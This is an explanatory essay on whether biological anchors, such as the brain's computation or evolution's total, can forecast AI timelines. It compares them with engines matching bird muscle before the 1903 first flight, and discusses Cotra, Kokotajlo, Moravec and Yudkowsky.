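# Bird flight and powered aircraft as a precedent for estimating AI's computing needs from biology

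## Compute anchors, and why people compare brains with birds

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence start from biology. A forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, or how much all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed in total, and then works out when an AI developer could afford the same amount. The forecast is usually for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Both defenders and critics of the method cite the invention of the aeroplane. Birds were proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane, just as human brains are proof that a physical object can do science.

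Suppose an engineer in 1890 knew how much power a kilogram of bird muscle delivers and had a chart of how fast engines were getting lighter for their power. Could the engineer have used these to predict the decade of the first aeroplane, which flew in 1903? If so, a forecaster with a decent estimate of how much computation the brain does and a chart of computer prices may be able to do the same for AI. If not, it matters what the engineer was missing.

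### Compute anchors

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and total FLOP measures the computation used to train a neural network. Training fits the network to data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. A compute anchor is an estimate, starting from some biological quantity, of how much computation it will take to build transformative AI.

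The most detailed set of anchors comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Most of the anchors depend on the brain's computing speed, which nobody can measure directly. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith put it between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. His core calculation multiplies the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses by about one spike per second at each synapse and perhaps one FLOP per spike. This gives 10^15 FLOP per second, which Cotra takes as the central value.

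The lifetime anchor, the simplest, is the amount of computation one human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thinks this is probably far too low. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program whose training run was the most expensive of 2019, had already used about 10^23 FLOP, so a company could have gone well past the lifetime figure for between $30 million and $1 billion. If that had been enough, some company would presumably have done it. Machines also learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and by roughly another factor of ten after discounting amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

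The evolution anchor, at the other end, is the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplies about 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 FLOP per second and gets 10^41 FLOP. The rate assumes that the average ancestor was a nematode, a tiny worm, with about 10^21 alive at any moment and each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second. Very small animals are so numerous that their nervous systems rival those of large-brained animals in total computation. The anchor is most useful as an approximate upper bound. Cotra gives a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020, because evolution was under no pressure to economise on computation and its populations were much larger than a search for intelligence would need.

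Most of Cotra's weight falls on three neural-network anchors in between. These borrow only the brain's speed from biology and fill in the rest from machine-learning practice. The calculation has this form:

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the computation the finished model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in one second. Cotra sets it at about 10^16, ten times the brain's figure, to allow for engineers doing worse than evolution. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 for a network that does this much computation, if it resembles current ones. K P^α is the number of training examples the network needs, with K and α taken from theory and from experiments on smaller networks. Since α is about 0.8, data needs grow almost in proportion to size. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of activity needed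 to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning to run a company.

Cotra also includes a genome anchor, which keeps the brain's computing speed but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. This anchor is included because evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, rather than among large brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design anything so compact.

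| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain over 32 years (10^24 FLOP) | 10^28 after adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed; horizon around 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed and genome size; horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed; horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
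| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed; horizon around a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Summaries of the report often give rounder numbers for the neural-network anchors; Astral Codex Ten, for example, gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36.

Little of the spread among the three neural-network anchors comes from biology, because all three start from the same comparison with the human brain. They differ in H, which Cotra lets range over nine orders of magnitude and names as the biggest source of uncertainty. H depends on which tasks a transformative system must learn, and on how much of what it learns over seconds carries over to tasks that take months, so measuring neurons will not settle it. Someone who fully accepts that comparison can therefore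 still misestimate the compute needed by a factor of a million.

### From an amount to a date

An anchor is an amount of arithmetic. To convert it into a year, Cotra estimates when some project will be able to afford that amount, using projections of three trends. In these projections, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the FLOP required for a fixed result every two to three years. The largest training run costs about $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

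If the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, the bill in 2020 would have been $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, because a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. That is far more money than exists. By 2040 the price of computing has halved eight times. If algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, the bill halves another eight times, for a total reduction of about 65,000-fold, to roughly $150 billion. Over the same period, spending rises from $1 billion to about $180 billion, so it becomes enough to cover the bill around 2040, which is the forecast date.

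People can take such loose estimates seriously because the trends are exponential. Raising the requirement a thousandfold, which would be an unacceptable error in most engineering, delays the crossing by only about a decade. A modest error in one of the growth rates gets less attention, but compounded over twenty years it can shift the date as much as a large error in the anchor.

Cotra's weighted mixture of all six anchors gave a median of 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and about 78% by 2100, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. That median now looks much too late, mostly because the model's growth rates were too low. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms using it, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the model's forecast of 3.6-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February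 2026). Most of the gap came from algorithms. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the model's output.

The date also has a narrower meaning than people tend to give it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, stresses Cotra's statement that the model estimates when the necessary computation becomes attainable and does not directly estimate when transformative AI arrives. Cotra expected the two dates to differ, with transformative AI coming either later or earlier than the computation. In the first few years, missing datasets or testing could hold developers back even if they had the computers. Over several decades, somebody might well find a cheaper route that doesn't involve training one enormous network.

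The equivalent for an engineer in 1890 would be a forecast of when a sufficiently light engine will go on sale. Whether that also forecasts when powered flight will be possible depends on what else an aeroplane needs.

### What an aeroplane needs

Four forces act on an aeroplane. Weight pulls it down. Lift, which the wings produce by pushing air downward, holds it up. Drag is the air's resistance to its forward motion, and thrust, from a propeller or a jet, works against drag. When the aeroplane flies level at a constant speed, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag.

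Lift grows with the area of the wing and the square of its speed, so a small wing has to move fast. Drag has two main sources. One is the friction and bluntness of the whole aircraft, which cause more drag as speed rises. The other is lift itself, because a wing producing lift leaves a wake of moving air and the aircraft has to supply the energy in that wake. This second kind of drag is greatest when the aircraft flies slowly. The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the amount of lift an aircraft gets per unit of drag. For a glider in still air, L/D equals the number of metres it travels forward for each metre of height it loses.

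The power requirement follows in three steps. Lift must equal the weight, m g, where m is the total mass of the aircraft and g the acceleration due to gravity. Drag is then the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, m g / (L/D), and thrust has to match it. Power is force times speed, so moving at speed V against that drag takes m g V / (L/D). A propeller passes on only a fraction η of the engine's power to the aircraft as useful thrust, and the engine has to make up the difference:

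P = m g V / (η × L/D)

The engine power needed for level flight rises in direct proportion to an aircraft's mass and speed. A more efficient propeller or a higher lift-to-drag ratio reduces it, and doubling the ratio at the same speed halves the power needed. Climbing takes extra power because the engine must also lift the aircraft's weight.

The engine is itself part of m, and this is why power per kilogram matters more than power. Suppose the engine makes up a fraction f of the aircraft's total mass. Dividing the formula by the engine's mass gives the power-to-weight ratio that the engine must reach:

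power per kilogram of engine = g V / (f × η × L/D)

If an engine falls far short of this figure, a bigger one of the same type won't make the design work. It adds weight as well as power, and f is always less than one because the frame and the pilot also have weight.

Roughly the same equation holds for a bird, with flight muscle as the engine and the beating wing as the propeller. This is the physical reason to care about muscle parity, the time at which engines deliver as much power per kilogram as bird flight muscle. A machine that matched a bird in speed, L/D, η and the engine's share of total mass would need the same power per kilogram of engine as the bird needs per kilogram of flight muscle. But a machine that carries a person is bigger than any living bird. Enlarging a bird without changing its shape increases its weight with the cube of its length but its wing area only with the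 square, so the larger version has to fly faster and needs more power per kilogram. Better wings or a better propeller reduce that requirement. Muscle parity is therefore somewhere near the real threshold, but how near depends on the efficiency of the wings and propeller, which designers improve by studying aerodynamics and which can't be read from engine weights alone.

The formula does not include control, so an aeroplane can have all the power the formula requires and still crash within seconds of takeoff. An aircraft can pitch its nose up or down, roll to one side, or yaw left or right, and a gust can start any of these motions. The pilot or the shape of the aircraft has to correct them before they grow.

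Nobody has an equation like this for intelligence. Cotra's model instead uses curves that researchers fitted to smaller networks. People disagree about whether AI has any counterpart to control in flight.

### Three readings of the precedent

Writers disagree about how well the engineer of 1890 could have predicted when powered flight would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that muscle parity did predict the date, at least to the decade, and that the lifetime anchor should therefore be taken more seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whose December 2021 essay attacked Cotra's report, holds that the date depends on knowing how to build the technology, and that evolution and engineers use resources too differently for a forecaster to predict that date from biology. A third view is that biology provides a rough measure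 that needs correcting. Astral Codex Ten comes close to this view, on the grounds that evolved designs usually beat engineered ones by some finite factor, often a few orders of magnitude, which a forecaster can estimate and add to the error bars.

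## The case that flight arrived when engines matched bird muscle

Kokotajlo wrote the post on birds and planes in January 2021 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Its main target is the common argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo thinks this is almost no evidence, since birds were all of these things in 1903 and aeroplanes flew anyway. The post uses the claim about engines and muscle as further support. If flight arrived when engines matched birds, it is reasonable to expect advanced AI at around the time when developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. This milestone closely resembles Cotra's lifetime anchor.

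### Shorty and Longs

The post begins with a dialogue between the invented characters Shorty, who expects AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. They argue twice, once about AI and once about flying machines, and the two arguments match line by line.

| | AI, around 2021 | Flying machines, late 1800s |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks should reach human ability. | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines that do the same should fly. |
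| Longs | Brains seem to learn by a different rule. They also grow new neurons, and may depend on chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. | Birds flap, while machines have propellers. Birds also grow new feathers, and may depend on air passing between the feathers, which an anatomical diagram leaves out. |
| Shorty | The key variables are size and training time. Once both match a human's, the details should take a few years. | The key variables are engine power and engine weight. Once engines beat bird muscle, the details should take a few years. |
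| Longs | Nobody knows what the key variables are. Brains learn from much less data, and nobody knows why. | Nobody knows what the key variables are. Birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knows how. |
| Longs | Evolution took billions of generations to produce humans, so engineers may have to search the way evolution did. | Evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers may have to search the way evolution did. |

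Longs's biological objections to AI came from a friend of Kokotajlo's who had read a draft. Kokotajlo pasted them in and then wrote the flight column to match, so the dialogue shows that somebody could have objected to flying machines this way in 1895, but not whether anybody did. That is enough for its main purpose. Longs's points about birds are sensible, and some of them were true, yet a working airplane was eight years away. If an objection would have sounded just as good eight years before success, hearing it today tells you little about how long success will take.

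Shorty's side of the dialogue treats size and training time as the key variables for AI, meaning the measurable inputs whose growth is supposed to decide when an invention becomes feasible. Kokotajlo admits in a footnote that the post gives no argument for this. There is such an argument for flight, because the power needed per kilogram of engine follows from the forces on the aircraft. Kokotajlo also deliberately leaves "size" and "training time" vague, so the post doesn't commit him to Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP, and he says he is open to the milestone being further away than it looks.

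### The graph

The evidence for Shorty is a graph of the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. Engines improved over the period and reached the bar at about the time aeroplanes first flew. Amogh Nanjajjar, Kokotajlo's research assistant, collected the data.

Kokotajlo began writing with no data, only an intuition that power-to-weight ratio was what mattered. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. The full dataset later showed the trend he expected. He describes these as two successful predictions by Shorty, "in some sense". They were predictions about what a dataset would contain. He could easily have been wrong, because he knew when aeroplanes were invented but not how engines of the time compared with birds. He also had not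 tried a dozen variables and kept the one that fitted. The predictions deserve some credit, but an engineer in 1890 would have had a harder job, having to pick the variable without knowing when, or whether, anyone would fly.

Kokotajlo reports three weaknesses in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines that the two had heard about. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive rather than just its engine. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species.

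Kokotajlo argues that an outstandingly light engine is probably not missing from the data, because it would have attracted comment and Nanjajjar would have noticed it. He also guesses that the engine makes up about half of a locomotive's weight, which would double the values of most of the steam points, though he checked that the two best ones need no correction. The date of muscle parity depends on the best engine available in each year, so adding a missing engine or raising the steam points could move parity earlier but not later. If parity came decades before 1903, the case would be in trouble, because engineers would have had a good enough engine for decades without flying.

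Nanjajjar searched further and found no sign that other bird species differ much, and Kokotajlo says the graph would look basically the same if the true figure were double or half. He is probably right about the broad picture, but the effect on the date depends on how fast engines were improving. If their power-to-weight ratio doubled every ten years, an error of a factor of two would shift parity by ten years, which is all the precision he claims. If they were improving much faster just before 1903, the error would matter less. Human muscle at its best delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, and Kokotajlo suggests in a note that the first aeroplane engines may also have been the first engines to do substantially better than a person pedalling or flapping. If so, engines went most of the way from human to bird level in a short time, and the exact figure for birds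 hardly affects the date.

### Who flew first, and in which decade

Before seeing the graph, Kokotajlo had heard a different explanation from a friend who had read a book on the invention of flight. The friend said the Wrights won because they studied birds and experimented relentlessly, including with wind tunnels. Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment explain who invented the aeroplane, but thinks the power-to-weight ratio of engines explains the decade in which it was invented.

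When many people are working on an invention, the available engine could well determine roughly when it arrives, while understanding determines who succeeds first. Suppose ten teams are working on flight and none has a good enough engine. When the engine appears, the team with the best understanding succeeds first, but if that team had never existed, another would have succeeded a few years later.

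The graph alone can't establish this, though, because there was only one first flight and the engine curve crosses the bar only once. If knowledge of wings and control happened to mature in the same years as engines, the graph would look the same, and taking away that knowledge would have delayed flight just as much as taking away the engines. Separating the two explanations requires cases where one ingredient was present without the other. Kokotajlo's case would be stronger if there were good gliders with good controls that lacked only a light engine, and weaker if light engines were fitted to machines that nobody could control.

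### Why surplus power would make the problem easier

Kokotajlo has an argument for expecting power to dominate that doesn't depend on the graph. Computation can replace ideas in two ways, he says. Researchers can use it to search for the ideas, or they can make the system itself bigger, so that it works with fewer ideas in it. He puts more weight on making the system bigger, and illustrates this with engines. Spelled out, the argument runs:

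1. The more power an engine delivers for its weight, the more designs will fly, including simple and inefficient ones.
2. The more designs will fly, the less insight an inventor needs to find one of them.
3. Engines were getting better and would have kept getting better without the Wright brothers.
4. So somebody would eventually have flown, even if nobody had had the Wrights' insights.

In AI, network size and training time play the role of engine power. Neural networks reliably improve as they grow, so if building human-level AI with a brain-sized network turns out to be very hard, developers can try again with ten times the parameters and ten times the training, and then do it again. He says this makes it easier to find some design that works, but doesn't rescue any particular design that fails. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred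 times more powerful. Developers also don't have to copy a human being, since sufficiently powerful research tools would count as transformative too.

The physics of level flight supports the premise about designs, as far as lift and thrust are concerned. By the power formula, if speed and the engine's share of total mass stay the same, an engine with a hundred times the power per kilogram can fly an aircraft whose propeller efficiency times lift-to-drag ratio is a hundred times lower. A designer with that engine could therefore use very inefficient wings.

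But this shows only that flight would have come eventually, whereas Shorty said it would come within a few years. If engines doubled in power-to-weight every ten years, they would have taken about 66 years to build up a hundredfold surplus over bird muscle, and an inventor relying on surplus power alone would have flown around 1970. To conclude that flight would have come that decade, Kokotajlo needs either a small surplus to be enough or the missing insights to be easy enough that somebody would soon have had them.

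The argument is stronger for AI because computation grows much faster than engine power did. Ten times the parameters and ten times the training require a hundred times the FLOP. At the growth rate that Astral Codex Ten reported for effective compute, about 10.7-fold a year, developers gain a factor of a hundred in about two years. Some of that growth comes from better algorithms, which are themselves insights, so the wait for raw computation alone is longer, though still far shorter than 66 years. Someone could therefore think that computation is a fairly good substitute for understanding now, even if engine power was a poor one in 1903.

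### The rotor craft that would have tipped over

Kokotajlo sketched a U-shaped craft to show how crude a flying machine could be with a hundred times the power. It had a low centre of gravity, a helicopter-style rotor on each tip, and a small propeller on a turret for steering. The weight at the bottom of the U was meant to keep the craft upright, but he later added a note to the post saying that it wouldn't.

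The mistake is common enough among designers to have a name, the pendulum rocket fallacy. A pendulum hangs from a fixed pivot, so when the bob swings to one side, its weight pulls it back. Rotors fixed to a craft tilt with it, so their thrust still acts along the same line through the craft's centre of gravity, where gravity also acts. Neither force turns the craft back upright, however low the weight sits. The craft slides in the direction of the tilt, and the next gust can tip it further, so the pilot or some mechanism has to sense the tilt and correct it.

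In a later self-review, Kokotajlo writes that he still endorses the post, but that his example "inadvertently contradicted, rather than illustrated" the point. He says the embarrassment made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

The error shows a limit on how far power can replace understanding. A hundredfold surplus of power would have lifted the craft easily but wouldn't have kept it level, because the power formula doesn't include stability. Kokotajlo missed this despite advantages that no inventor of 1895 had, including a century of aircraft to look at. But he was illustrating a point in an essay. Someone who built the craft would have discovered the problem on the first hop, and spare power would have helped indirectly, by carrying heavier control gear and sturdier frames that survive more crashes. Surplus power can make up for poor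 performance on anything the formula includes, but for other requirements it only allows more attempts at finding the missing idea.

### What the brain's complexity is evidence of

The other supporting argument concerns evolution. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which transformative AI needs only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Would human brains look any different in that world? He thinks not, for several reasons:

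- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth harder, so evolution would favour clever tricks that fit the same ability into a smaller brain.
- A childhood ten times longer would give an animal far more chances to die before reproducing, so evolution would favour built-in instincts over learning.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds such optimisations at no extra cost.
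- A brain with no instincts might be very capable and still fail to pursue reproduction. Much of the brain's complexity may exist to direct behaviour rather than to produce ability.

If brains would look the same whether or not a simple design suffices, we can't tell from their appearance whether one does. Birds fit this pattern. People before the Wrights watched buzzards soar without understanding that the birds were riding rising air, and there is still no full aerodynamic theory of flapping flight, although aeroplanes long ago made one unnecessary for human purposes.

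This reasoning works for the fairly specific case he describes. A model ten times the brain's size, with ten times the training a person gets in a lifetime, would use a hundred times the computation of one human lifetime, or about 10^26 FLOP on Cotra's figures. If a simple design worked at the brain's own size with only a lifetime of training, evolution would have been less likely to produce a complicated brain. The brain's complexity is therefore some evidence against reaching human ability at the lifetime anchor, but very little evidence against reaching it with a few orders of magnitude more computation.

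### Property X and the example of data efficiency

Kokotajlo derives from this a test for arguments that transformative AI is far away because nobody knows how to give AI some property X, which matters to how the brain works and took evolution a long time to produce. He thinks such an argument fails unless it also shows that transformative AI needs X, and that researchers won't work out X soon after they have large enough networks and enough training time. Aeroplanes never needed to flap, soar or match the energy efficiency of birds. If AI needs X, researchers can search for it by computer, make the problem easier with still larger networks, or borrow from biology.

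His worked example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The bad version of the argument is only that humans learn from far less data than AI does. The improved version adds and defends two missing premises. The first is that AI needs this ability, because transformative work means tasks like running companies, leading armies and designing chips. A slow learner would make serious mistakes in such jobs, and the world would change before it had gathered enough experience. The second is that the ability won't come soon, because decades of attempts have failed. Larger networks do learn from less data, but on the current trend they would still need more than humans do after growing by a few more orders of magnitude. Finding a better architecture might take nearly as much search as evolution did. Efficient learning also doesn't seem to require a brain-sized network, so if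 researchers can't achieve it in small networks after decades, one more decade with large ones may not help.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it. He made up its factual claims as examples of what would persuade him if true, and some of them looked false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or flight control. Both arguments would have failed, because aeroplanes could do without energy efficiency, and control, though necessary, turned out not to be hard enough to cause a long delay.

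It is fair to ask sceptics to meet this test, but Shorty has a burden of proof too. Someone who forecasts from size and training time is claiming that AI will gain every other necessary property within a few years, including properties nobody has thought to list. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to have shown this. He calls the precedent of flight weak evidence for the brain-and-lifetime milestone, and says he would like a study of other attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. If flight proved typical of them, he would count that as strong evidence for short timelines.

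### Moravec's raw power

The idea that power comes first and understanding follows, and the use of flight to defend it, are both much older than the 2021 post. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976), then at Stanford, blamed the disappointing progress of AI on computers that were about a million times too weak. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects had demonstrated flight long before people managed it. Without enough power for its weight, he wrote, flight is "heartbreakingly difficult", but with enough power a roof shingle will fly. He argued that engineers do best to refine their aerodynamics after some experience with mediocre aeroplanes, and that AI researchers looking for efficient methods on weak computers were like people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles.

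Moravec used flight to argue about the order in which to do things. He did not compare engines with bird muscle or try to explain the date of the first flight. He estimated a biological threshold only for computing, and he did so in two ways. From the structure of the visual system, he calculated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second. A PDP-10, a typical large research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He also treated the brain as 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again got a gap of about a million. Both figures describe the speed of a finished mind and, unlike Cotra's anchors, leave out the computation needed to train it.

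Moravec expected that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware by about 1986. A machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them, and human equivalence needed a million machines. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. Electronics prices had until then fallen tenfold every five years, and at that rate the same thousandfold drop would have taken fifteen years.

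John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, presumably wrote a sharp reply to Moravec that is kept in his Stanford files. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) grants that the quickest route to AI may well include a million-fold increase in power. But it disputes that current ideas would be enough even with a billion-fold increase, and calls Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". It argues that if Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it slowly and show people the result. By Moravec's own numbers, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

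An aeroplane with a tenth of the power it needs can't take off, but a computer with a tenth of the computing power can still finish the same calculation in ten times as long, provided it has enough memory. Lack of speed alone therefore can't explain why nobody could demonstrate a method that was supposed to exist, though it can explain why nobody had found one. Moravec also argued that faster machines would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher gets fewer than four tries a week.

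Moravec's first essay implied that the hardware would arrive in 1986. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he kept the same view but moved the date later. By then he also supported the view with AI's own record, arguing that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware.

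## The case that knowledge decided the date and matched resources mislead

Between those two essays, Moravec made another forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated from the circuits of the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and projected that the best supercomputers would be that fast by 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, so the projection was very accurate for one made two decades ahead, but nobody had human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* starts from this case. The essay is an invented dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, with somebody on the internet who has added up all the computation in evolution, and with Open Philanthropy, and gives all three much the same answer.

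Moravec may not have made quite the forecast that Yudkowsky attributes to him. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Cotra, replied in the comments that Moravec seemed to mean something like 2010 to 2030, with wide error bars. Another reader found a page in the book that gives 2028 as the date for human equivalence, which as of late 2026 is not obviously a bad guess. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the forecast having failed, though, because he thinks Moravec had no good reason for the date, even if it had turned out to be right.

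### Three quantities and one graph

On Yudkowsky's account, three quantities settle when AI arrives:

- **Available hardware, H:** how much computing power developers can get in a given year.
- **Available knowledge, K:** how much they understand about cognition and algorithms in that year.
- **Required hardware, R:** how much computing power it takes to build AI with a given amount of knowledge.

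AI becomes possible in the first year t when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Hardware improves every year, and the amount needed to build AI falls as knowledge accumulates. Yudkowsky is confident that AI will come eventually because the hardware available must at some point meet the hardware needed.

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware is required at each level of knowledge. Only available hardware can be graphed, using the speeds and prices of computers. Knowledge has no unit, and counting papers doesn't measure it because researchers can publish more without learning more. Plotting required hardware would take examples of human-level AI built at several levels of knowledge, and in 2021 nobody had built one at any level. The brain supplies one point, the hardware that evolution needed using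 evolution's methods. Human engineers use other methods, so their curve may not go anywhere near that point.

Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true and the minimum were now 200, the cleverest people, with an IQ of 190, would be able to destroy the world 15 years from now. But nobody knows the current minimum, so even a perfectly reliable trend gives no date.

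The Moravec of the dialogue replies that an error of three orders of magnitude in his brain estimate would move the date by only about ten years. Cotra's loose estimates are tolerable for the same reason. Yudkowsky answers that this treats the brain figure as a noisy measurement of required hardware, when it measures something else. If so, there is no reason to expect the true requirement to be within three orders of magnitude of it, or to expect errors in both directions to be equally likely. He adds that Moravec could have checked his assumption in 1988. If engineers could give a machine an animal's abilities by matching the animal's computation, the supercomputers of the day should have come much closer to the vision and agility of a spider.

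He does think that knowing more about minds reduces the hardware needed to build one. Someone who knew nothing about them could still, in principle, get one by rerunning evolution, which he estimates would take about 10^43 operations, while someone who knew enough could run one on less computation than a brain uses. His best reason for the second claim is that neurons are slow. Most fire at most 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance must take no more than about a hundred sequential steps, and the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't always true. He also notes that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. This is weaker evidence, since wasteful wiring doesn't imply wasteful algorithms, though it does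 suggest that evolution leaves a lot of room for improvement.

On this view, the lifetime anchor is roughly the computation needed to build AI if people know a great deal about how to do it, and the evolution anchor is roughly what they need if they know almost nothing. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart in Cotra's report, so what people know could matter far more than any error in counting synapses. Yudkowsky estimates that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small corrections, has already lowered the requirement about ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary figure. He offers this estimate to people who insist on anchoring to biology, and he doesn't think it would give them a date either.

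Cotra's model includes knowledge as the rate at which better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed. Yudkowsky objects that a new method can often do things the old one couldn't do with any realistic amount of computing power. He illustrates this by applying Cotra's rate to the past. If the requirement halves every two to three years, algorithms improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so a programmer with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should have been able to match anything AI did in 2021. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

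Knowledge was also the input that Cotra misjudged most. She based her estimate of its growth mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Astral Codex Ten puts her estimate at about 1.3-fold a year, compared with a measured threefold. This error supports Yudkowsky's view that the growth of knowledge is hard to predict, but the comparison also shows that researchers can measure that growth afterwards, at least while they keep improving the same general kind of system.

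### The same quantities in flight

Yudkowsky's essay mentions aeroplanes only to remark that people foresaw heavier-than-air flight but not that it would come in 1903. His three quantities still carry over easily to flight. Available hardware is the power per kilogram of the best engine on sale, and knowledge is what designers know about wings, propellers and control. Required hardware is the power per kilogram an engine needs to fly a plane, given that knowledge.

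For flight, an engineer who can estimate the aircraft's speed, its lift-to-drag ratio and the other terms in the power formula can calculate how much power per kilogram the engine needs. The engineer can also calculate how much a discovery would lower that requirement. If somebody learns to build wings with twice the lift-to-drag ratio, and the other terms stay the same, the engine needs only half the power per kilogram. If engines were doubling in power per kilogram every ten years, that discovery would bring flight forward by ten years.

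The engineer still has to guess when better wings will be developed, and has no formula for how long it will take to learn to control the machine. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge therefore applies to flight too, but it weakens the engineer's forecast less, because the engineer can calculate how much extra engine power would make up for a given gap in knowledge. The AI forecaster can't calculate how much extra FLOP would make up for a missing idea.

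### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against compute anchors is about energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AI arrived once machines could consume as much of a resource as the brain does, it should have arrived with the first computers, which engineers could already supply with 20 watts. It didn't, so we can't in general date AI by when machines match the brain's consumption of a resource.

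Yudkowsky accepts the obvious objection that computers use energy very differently from brains, but he argues that they use computation very differently too. He thinks people find the energy comparison silly only because they know how both sides of it work: neurons burn sugar to pump ions, and chips switch currents through transistors. Nobody knows in comparable detail what the brain does with its computation or what the first human-level AI will do with its own. He thinks this ignorance makes the computation comparison look better than it is, writing that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Anyone who learned the details would presumably find differences as large as those between ion pumps and transistors, and should discount the comparison now.

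This is a good argument against picking a resource because it is easy to count, but it would also rule out sensible comparisons, such as the power per kilogram of bird muscle and petrol engines. Muscle contracts protein fibres using energy from food, while a petrol engine burns vapour in a cylinder. Comparing them still makes sense because the power needed to stay up depends on weight, speed and drag, however the animal or machine produces it. The comparison remains reasonable once we know how muscles and engines work, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoning would lead one to expect it to look silly.

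Flight has its own version of the 20-watt mistake. Steam engines had delivered more total power than any bird since the early eighteenth century, so a forecaster who matched total power would have expected aeroplanes in the age of sail. The physics of flight requires comparing power divided by weight instead. A forecaster needs a theory of flight to know which resource to compare, in what units, and why a different mechanism can do the same job with the same amount.

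The 20-watt argument leaves compute anchors standing only if something plays the part of that theory. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky describes a world in which he would want to see a forecast based on watts:

- People have a sensible measure of the power that goes into useful computation, leaving out waste.
- AI gets systematically better as it uses more of this power.
- AI's power use is just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
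- AI is just starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which were probably important in evolution.
- AI seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around an insect's power use.
- Nobody has a better measure with the same properties.

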